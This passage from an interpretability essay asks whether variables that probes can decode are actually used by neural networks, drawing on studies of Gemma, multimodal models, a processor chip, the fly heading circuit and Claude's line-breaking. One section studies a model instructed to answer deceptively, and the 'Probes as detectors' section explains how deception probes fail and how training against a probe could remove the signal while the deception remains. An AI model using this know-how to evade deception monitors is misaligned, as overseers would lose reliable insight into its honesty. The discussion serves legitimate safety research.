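Some of the variables may also be less decodable than the probes' accuracies suggest. The network fills in about 82% of Sudoku cells correctly, so a probe that always output "correct" would be right about 82% of the time, and the trained probe scored only 82.5%. Similarly, the network finds a valid path through about 93% of mazes, and the probe for valid paths scored 95.7%. It would not be surprising if erasing the direction found by such a probe made no difference.

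The researchers also looked for important features with sparse autoencoders. Removing the 50 most active features lowered Sudoku accuracy by 3.6 points, and removing 50 random ones lowered it by 3.4. They take this as evidence that the computation is spread across the state. However, about 88% of the 2,048 features were active less than 0.1% of the time or never, so few of the random 50 would have had much effect. Both drops more likely came from replacing the network's activity with the autoencoder's imperfect copy of it.

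Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, avoided this problem by subtracting only the chosen features and leaving the rest of the activity unchanged. They gave the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements, told it to answer deceptively, and compared its preference for "True" or "False" before and after each ablation. A linear probe on layer 20 separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98, which means it had a 98% chance of ranking a random true statement above a random false one. Choice probability in neurons is the same measure.

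They ranked the autoencoder's 16,384 features by how closely each feature's direction aligned with the probe's, and separately by how sensitive the model's preference was to small changes in the feature. Only two features were in the top 16 of both lists, although we would expect almost none by chance. Removing features that ranked highly on both lists flipped 13 to 27% of answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that ranked highly only on the probe list flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

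Further tests compared other ways of choosing 16 features:

| What they removed | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| The probe's whole direction | 18.1% |
| Features that contribute most to the probe's output | 17.6% |
| Features that rank highly on both lists | 12.1% |
| Features most closely aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| Features to which the answer is most sensitive | 5.4% |
| Random features | 0.8% |

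Removing the probe's whole direction changed nearly a fifth of the answers, so the model does not ignore this variable. The probe's weights alone don't show which features matter, because a feature's contribution to the probe's output is its activity multiplied by its alignment with the probe. For example, a feature with an alignment of 0.9 and an activity of 0.1 contributes 0.09, while one with an alignment of 0.3 and an activity of 5 contributes 1.5. When Tiwari and colleagues took activity into account, 16 features had almost as much effect as the whole direction.

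The difference between shared and probe-only features is less secure than it appears from the headline figures. When the researchers chose features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half, shared features flipped 12.2% of answers and probe-only features flipped 8.5%. The evidence also comes from a single preprint that mainly examines one layer of one model.

Removing the shared features did not make the model more honest either. In one test of 800 statements, removing them flipped 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The features seem to push the model towards saying "True", whether or not that is correct.

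Zhang and colleagues found larger mismatches in other models. In Qwen3-VL-8B, activity along a single random direction distinguished navigation from Boolean questions with 82.5% accuracy on average. Accuracy was only 54% along the direction between text and images, yet erasing that direction hurt performance on a spatial task more than erasing any of 100 random directions. In BAGEL, a similar direction distinguished the questions with 73% accuracy, but erasing it did not selectively harm spatial reasoning.

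Another model, Emu3, answered only 12 to 18% of the navigation questions correctly, although a probe could decode whether the endpoint was ahead or behind with 90% accuracy. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model had the information but failed to use it. Alternatively, the probe may have computed part of the answer itself. It was most accurate at the earliest layer, where it could probably estimate the endpoint from the words in the instructions before the model had computed anything about the route.

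### Which patterns recur?

The most consistent finding is that a probe's accuracy poorly predicts how much an intervention will change the output. This holds for words, pictures and puzzles, and for both patching and ablation. The BERT experiments in the previous section also support it. Some of these networks may still use what the probes found. Sometimes the probe detected vocabulary, and sometimes the ablation probably left much of the information behind.

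Networks also repeatedly compensated for a change to a single layer. The Othello network restored an altered disc, BERT's later layers reconstructed information about parts of speech, and the counting network may have overwritten a patched count. If changing a variable in one layer doesn't affect the output, that is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't use the variable.

There is less evidence for the reverse mismatch, in which activity that a probe reads poorly has a large effect. It appears in the middle layers of the counting network and in Qwen3-VL-8B. In Qwen3-VL-8B, however, the probe was reading which task the model had received, so its failure is weak evidence about whether the direction carries spatial information.

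Other results rest on one study each. These include the transfer of a count through the token of an object present in both pictures, the concentration of the effect at layer 5 of Chameleon-7B, and the ranking of features in Gemma. The Othello result has more support, but mainly for the claim that the board state is present in the network. Li and colleagues ran their interventions on networks trained on a single game.

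Othello may be a favourable case because the network cannot reliably predict legal moves without something equivalent to the board, which the input does not supply directly. Researchers chose Othello partly for this reason, and several of the other studies set out to compare decodability with use and highlighted where they differ, so we can't estimate from these cases what proportion of decodable variables networks use.

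### Probes as detectors

For some purposes, it does not matter whether the network uses the variable. A smoke alarm detects fires even though smoke does not keep a fire burning. Similarly, a probe could warn that a language model is being deceptive by reading a by-product of deception, as long as the by-product reliably accompanies deception in the conditions where people rely on the probe.

Reliability is still a demanding requirement. Suppose a probe raises an alarm for 95% of deceptive answers and 1% of honest ones, and one answer in a thousand is deceptive. The proportion of alarms that are correct is then

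(0.95 × 0.001) / (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.09.

About nine in ten alarms would be false. A high AUROC is not enough to show that a probe is useful, because it doesn't measure the error rates at the alarm threshold or how common deception is.

The probe on Gemma distinguishes true statements from false ones, so it cannot detect a lie on its own. A monitor would have to compare the probe's output with the model's answer, and even a mismatch could be an honest mistake.

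A probe that relies on an accidental cue can fail without warning when conditions change. A probe trained on Chameleon-7B's two kinds of question would probably misclassify a navigation question written in the vocabulary of logic. Tiwari and colleagues cite 2026 work by Sahoo and colleagues in which highly accurate probes turned out to detect task format instead of the model's mode of reasoning. If all the deceptive examples in a training set share a format, a deception probe could detect that format instead of deception and still do well on held-out examples from that set.

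A 2025 study by Long and colleagues, also cited by Tiwari and colleagues, found that a model's representations related to truth change when it is told to deceive. A probe trained only on honest answers might therefore become less reliable when the model is deceiving, which is what the probe is meant to detect. Researchers can check for this by testing the probe on other instructions, topics and formats, including negated statements. The Gemma probe's training method allowed for negation by separating a statement's truth from whether it was affirmative or negated.

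Equally accurate probes may also fail in different ways. Tiwari and colleagues trained another type of probe on Gemma, varying the penalty on large weights. Accuracy on the training data stayed between 98% and 100%, but the probe with the strongest penalty and the probe with no penalty shared only about four of their 30 most important features. Their outputs would be similar as long as those features varied together, but could diverge if the features stopped doing so. Running several such probes at once might therefore reveal that conditions have changed, though probes that rely on the same accidental cue would still fail together.

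Evidence that a model uses the activity a deception probe detects becomes more valuable if developers train the model to score low on that probe. If the activity is only a by-product of deception, training could remove it and leave the deception intact. If the model needs the activity to deceive, removing it should also change the behaviour, at least until the model learns to carry the same information in another direction in its activations.

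## If a variable is used, does knowing that explain the computation?

In most of the cases so far, researchers could decode a variable but did not know whether the system used it. Jonas and Kording's processor does use its clock and read-write signal, but the components that tracked these signals did not show how it adds two numbers or chooses its next instruction. Knowing that a system uses a variable can therefore leave its computation unexplained, though this example is little evidence about whether systems use the variables that researchers can decode.

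### What the two signals leave out

We can estimate how much each signal could reveal about what the chip is doing. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, give the standard definitions. The entropy H(x) measures our uncertainty about x, and the mutual information between x and y is the amount by which knowing y reduces it:

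I(x; y) = H(x) − H(x|y).

Let x be the game that the chip is running. If the three games are equally likely, our uncertainty about x, H(x), is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The clock alternates the same way in every game, so it carries no information about x, and our uncertainty is still 1.58 bits after we watch it.

The read-write line shows whether the chip is writing to memory, but not what it writes or why. If we assume that 10% of cycles are writes, the line's entropy is

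−0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47 bits per cycle.

This is an upper limit, because earlier cycles may help to predict the next one. A byte of data can carry up to 8 bits. The pattern of reads and writes probably differs between games, so a long recording of the line might be enough to identify the game. But an analyst could recognise Pitfall this way without learning anything about how the chip runs it.

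A signal can carry little information and still be essential. If a chip's clock stops, everything else on the chip stops too. Entropy measures how many possibilities a signal can distinguish, not how much the system depends on it.

### Transistors that only one game needs

Interventions can show that a system needs a part without showing what the part does. Jonas and Kording forced each transistor on in turn and checked whether the chip still got far enough to draw the first frame of each game:

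| Games that failed to draw a first frame | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors, so one of them is probably off by one.)

A researcher who found that disabling one of the 186 transistors stopped only Donkey Kong might call it a Donkey Kong transistor. Jonas and Kording consider this "grossly misleading" because the transistors implement simple functions, such as parts of an adder, that any program can use.

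For example, suppose that forcing a transistor on holds the carry out of the adder's fourth column at 0. An adder works through binary numbers column by column, as people do on paper. In binary, 9 is 1001, and 9 + 9 is 10010, or 18. Without the carry, the adder returns 00010, or 2. It still returns 7 for 3 + 4, which needs no carry there. A game that adds 9 and 9 while starting up might fail, while games that add only smaller numbers start normally. The transistor's function is to help carry, and whether a game needs it depends on which numbers the game adds. Another game might need it too, which is why Jonas and Kording doubt that their results would generalise to other games.

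The test was also coarse. Each transistor could pass or fail in each of three games, so there were only eight possible outcomes. A fault in the clock would look the same as a fault in the circuit that fetches instructions, since either would prevent a picture from appearing. Some of the 1,565 transistors that seemed unnecessary may also matter after the first frame.

Larger ablations have the same problem. In Brown's *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (2014), a fictional neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers that have been hit with hammers. She selects those with faulty displays and finds that they all have damaged video cards. She correctly concludes that the display needs the video card, but this does not explain how the card produces an image. Jonas and Kording make the same point about removing the console's whole graphics chip, and regard locating a function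 as only an early step towards understanding.

### What would count as understanding?

Jonas and Kording discuss two standards for understanding a system besides replacing a part with a synthetic one. The biologist Yuri Lazebnik proposed that we understand a system when we can fix a broken one. David Marr and Tomaso Poggio distinguished three levels of understanding: what problem the system solves, what procedure it follows, and how its physical parts carry out that procedure. For addition on the chip, the problem is to find the sum of two numbers, the procedure is to add column by column and carry, and the physical parts are the transistors that make up the logic gates.

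The clock belongs mainly to the third level. Engineers can build processors that have no global clock but carry out the same instructions, so finding a clock does not reveal which procedure the chip follows. The read-write line is slightly more informative about the procedure, because it shows when the chip stores a result.

Jonas and Kording judge understanding of the processor against what engineers know about it. Engineers can name each module, point to the area of silicon it covers, and describe how its outputs depend on its inputs. Many electrical engineering students also know several ways to build a module with the same function. Unlike knowing that a component tracks the clock, this knowledge lets engineers predict what the adder will do with numbers it never received during a recording.

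This is a high standard, and we shouldn't expect any single analysis of a brain to meet it. It is a fair measure of how far a result is from an explanation, but a result that falls well short can still be useful.

### The value of a partial discovery

Someone who knew nothing about processors would learn something important from finding the clock. They could slow it down and see that the rest of the chip slowed down too. They could then record the chip's state once per cycle, when the circuits have settled, instead of at every timestep. The recording would become a series of states, each of which follows from the one before:

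next state = F(current state, input from memory).

This is the form of a finite state machine, which is how Jonas and Kording describe the processor. The read-write line would narrow the researcher's search considerably by showing on which cycles to look for stored results. The researcher would still have to work out F. The 3,510 transistors, each on or off, have up to 2³⁵¹⁰ combined states, which is too many to list, so the researcher would need to find the registers and adders that make F simple.

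In *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa defend partial findings in general. They argue that scientists often don't know what they are looking for until they find it, and that progress depends on collecting results that are ambiguous at first. They also warn that a definition can suggest more precision than a field can justify.

This is a good argument for reporting that a component matches a clock, and Jonas and Kording partly agree. They write that such results should help guide new experiments, as long as the results transfer from one chip to another, as findings in neuroscience should transfer between animals. They did not follow up the match, so their study shows how little it explains on its own but leaves open how much a researcher could learn from further experiments. Research on flies and on a language model gives a better idea of that.

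### How a fly keeps track of its heading

The ellipsoid body is a ring-shaped structure in the centre of a fruit fly's brain. In *Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration*, Seelig and Jayaraman (2015) held a fly's head still under a microscope while the fly walked on a ball that controlled a virtual scene. They imaged neurons whose branches divide the ring into 16 wedges. According to a review, *Spatial Navigation and the Central Complex*, activity rose together in about five or six neighbouring wedges, forming a "bump". The bump moved around the ring as the fly turned. Its position summarises the whole population's activity in one number, and it tracks a variable the researchers already knew, the fly's heading.

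So far this resembles the match with the clock. But Seelig and Jayaraman also changed what the fly could use to find its heading. The bump followed visual landmarks when there were any, and followed the fly's own movements in darkness. When the fly stood still in darkness, the bump stayed in place. This is hard to explain if the neurons only respond to what the fly sees, and suggests that the circuit stores and updates a heading.

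Theorists had already proposed a network that could do this, the ring attractor. A simplified version shows how it works. Suppose N neurons form a ring and neuron j prefers the heading θⱼ. The connection between neurons i and j has a strength of cos(θᵢ − θⱼ), so neighbours excite each other and neurons on opposite sides inhibit each other. If the activity, measured from its average, forms a bump centred on the heading φ, the total input to neuron i is

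Σ cos(θᵢ − θⱼ) cos(θⱼ − φ) = (N/2) cos(θᵢ − φ).

The sum runs over all neurons j. The input has the same shape and centre as the activity that produced it, so the bump can sustain itself at any heading, without landmarks. To move the bump, the network needs a second set of connections with an offset, cos(θᵢ − θⱼ − δ), which produce an input centred on φ + δ. If these connections are active only while the fly turns one way, the bump moves that way around the ring. With an offset of one wedge, or 22.5 degrees, four steps turn the stored heading by 90 degrees.

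If the circuit is a ring attractor, it should hold a heading even when that heading is wrong, which a mere match between its activity and the fly's heading would not predict. Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017), in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, tested this in flying flies whose neurons they could activate with light. They created an artificial bump of activity in a new position, and the circuit maintained it. The Simons Foundation article *In Fruit Fly Brain, A Ring for Navigation* (2017) explains that the new bump suppressed the original one, so the ring could not hold north and southwest at the same time. Kim, Rouault and colleagues also found local excitation and global inhibition between the neurons, and concluded that a ring attractor fits the results best.

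*Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* explains how the bump moves. It describes a second population of neurons that carries the fly's turning speed and connects to the heading neurons in a loop. Signals from this population push the bump around the ring, so it keeps tracking the fly's heading in the dark.

These experiments explain how the circuit stores and updates a heading, but replacing the bump is weaker evidence that the fly steers by it. *Coordination through Inhibition* (2021) tested behaviour more directly in freely moving flies that had to remember a direction. Disrupting the part of the circuit that stabilises the bump impaired the flies differently from disrupting the part that updates it. This result fits the model well, though disrupting neurons may also affect other signals they carry. A more specific test of use is to move the bump by a known angle and see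 whether the fly turns to compensate.

Knowing that an animal tracks its heading would not have been enough to work out this circuit. Neuroscientists have known for decades that some neurons in mammals track the direction of the head, even in darkness. Yet *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables* (2024) notes that nobody had been able to measure the pattern of connections between these neurons.

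Even the same kind of mechanism can be wired differently. In *The head direction circuit of two insect species*, Pisokas, Heinze and Webb (2020) simulated the heading circuits of the fruit fly and the desert locust based on their anatomy. Both could work as ring attractors, but a different pattern of inhibition let the fly's circuit respond faster to turns, while extra connections made the locust's more tolerant of noise. A component that tracked heading would look much the same in either insect.

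### How a language model breaks lines

Many documents limit the length of each line. To continue one correctly, a language model has to predict a line break when the next word will not fit, although its input is a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) with no visible layout. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In one example, lines have at most 50 characters and the current line has 42. The next word should be "aluminum", which needs ten characters including the space and full stop, so the model breaks the line.

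A linear probe on the activity after an early layer predicted the number of characters in the current line with an R² of 0.985. Gurnee and colleagues also averaged the activity for each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six principal components accounted for 95% of the variation between them, so they did not conclude from the probe's accuracy that the model stores the count along a single direction.

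They tested for use in two ways. Erasing these directions made the model's predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break, which suggests that the directions mostly serve this task. They also replaced the count in the aluminium example:

new activity = original activity − average for the original count + average for another count.

Changing only the six directions changed whether the model broke the line. By then, the researchers had shown that the model has a character count and uses it, which is about as much as engineers know about the clock from the design. They still had to explain how the model compares the count with the width of the line.

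Gurnee and colleagues found that attention heads, the parts of a language model that compare tokens and pass information between them, detect how close a line is to its end by rotating the curve. A curve is useful because, if the model stored the count and the width as two ordinary numbers, a head could only multiply them, and the product would not show how much room is left. In a simple example, a count of 42 in a line of 60 gives 2,520 with 18 characters left, while a count of 49 in a line of 50 gives a smaller product, 2,450, with one character left.

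Now put each number n on a circle at an angle of 2n degrees. A head that rotates the count i by 22 degrees and compares it with the width k gets

cos(2(k − i) − 22),

with the angle in degrees. This depends only on k − i, the number of characters left, and is largest when there are 11, whatever the width. One such head is not enough, because it gives the same result for 5 characters left as for 17. But a second head that rotates the count by 10 degrees gives 1 for 5 characters and about 0.91 for 17, so together they can tell the two apart.

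The real model's curve has more dimensions, but it works similarly. Before the rotation, the directions for matching counts and widths had a cosine of at most about 0.25. Afterward, the cosine was close to 1 for counts slightly below the width. The heads usually came in groups of about three, with each head most active at a different distance from the end of the line.

Late in the model, the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word are represented along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't. Gurnee and colleagues derived such a boundary from average activity and used it to predict line breaks in real data, with an AUROC of 0.91. The predictions were imperfect partly because they used only three dimensions and partly because the model cannot always predict the next word.

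Unlike the probe's accuracy, this explains why the count needs several dimensions and why one head is not enough. It also led Gurnee and colleagues to sequences of characters that divert the heads' attention and disrupt the counting. However, the explanation covers one model and one task, and much of the data was text they had wrapped artificially. They also note that this approach takes a lot of researchers' time and is easiest when the variables are known and continuous.

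According to a footnote in their paper, they first tried probing and patching alone and made little progress. In hindsight, they had trained probes for quantities the model does not represent cleanly, such as a combination of the current position and the line width. They got further by decomposing the model's activity into features without using labels, much as a sparse autoencoder does, and tracing which features influenced which others on a single example. They knew which variables to measure only after doing this. Jonas and Kording's list of 25 known signals has the same weakness as the probes, because an analyst can match components only to variables on the list.

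Matching a component to a variable was useful in the fly and the language model because researchers then asked what operation the system performs on the variable. The fly's circuit shifts a stored angle, and the language model rotates one curve to compare it with another. Jonas and Kording's analysis identified no such operation for the clock.

### Does the clock represent anything?

Researchers might hope to close the gap by setting a stricter standard for representation than the decoder's dictum. Kording and two colleagues later tried to do so. He told Penn Today that "representation" is among the most common words in neuroscience but can mean something very different from one professor to another.

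*A Philosophical Understanding of Representation for Neuroscience* (Baker, Lansdell and Kording, 2021) proposes four criteria for representation. Activity must correlate with what it represents, help to cause behaviour, have a causal role that other activity does not share, and serve a purpose that lets us say when the activity is wrong. The published version, *Three aspects of representation in neuroscience* (2022), has three criteria.

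The component that tracks the clock meets the first criterion, and the clock itself meets the second, since the chip cannot run a game without it. The third is harder to judge from a recording. Baker and colleagues say a researcher should propose a mechanism and show what distinctive part the activity plays in it. Someone with the chip's design can do this, because only the clock coordinates when circuits pass on their values, but an analyst with only the component cannot. Under the third criterion, a researcher therefore needs part of the explanation before claiming a representation.

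Under the fourth criterion, we have to ask what the clock would represent. Most plausibly, it represents that the circuits have had time to settle, so their values are ready to pass on. The clock is like a kitchen timer, which rings whether or not the potatoes are cooked. If an engineer runs the clock too fast, it will signal before an adder has finished, and a register will store the wrong sum. We can call this an error because the designers put the clock there to prevent it. In a brain, researchers have to infer the purpose from evolution, learning or an animal's goals, and Baker and colleagues point out that these are often unclear for complex behaviour.

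*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) offers similar criteria for language models. The activity must carry information about a property of the input, the model must use that information to perform its task, and the activity must be able to misrepresent the property. The clock meets the last two criteria only if we extend the first to cover the state of the chip's own circuits, because the clock carries no information about the program.

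Philosophers disagree about whether criteria for representation should include misrepresentation. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) considers it redundant for its own criteria. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out because representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything by themselves. It also objects that Harding's criteria depend on a particular task, which makes claims about representation less general. The clock is an easy case here because the chip needs it for every task.

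Pohl and colleagues instead ask whether activity is sensitive to a feature, specific to it, invariant to other features, and functional, meaning that later processing uses it. A component that tracks the clock closely in every game would do well on all four. Its invariance supports the claim that it represents the clock, but also means that it carries no information about which game is running.

These accounts help us decide whether a match counts as a representation, and most would exclude a by-product. But applying them to the clock tells us nothing more about how the chip adds. Harding describes showing use as only "a first step" in explaining why a system succeeds at a task.

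Her account does help with diagnosing failures. Her example is a language model that wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, perhaps because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. Likewise, if a processor overwrites memory during instructions that should only read it, an engineer who knows about the read-write line can check whether the line is low at the wrong moments. This partly meets Lazebnik's standard of being able to fix a broken system, but to repair the fault, the engineer would also need to know how the chip's other circuits set the line.
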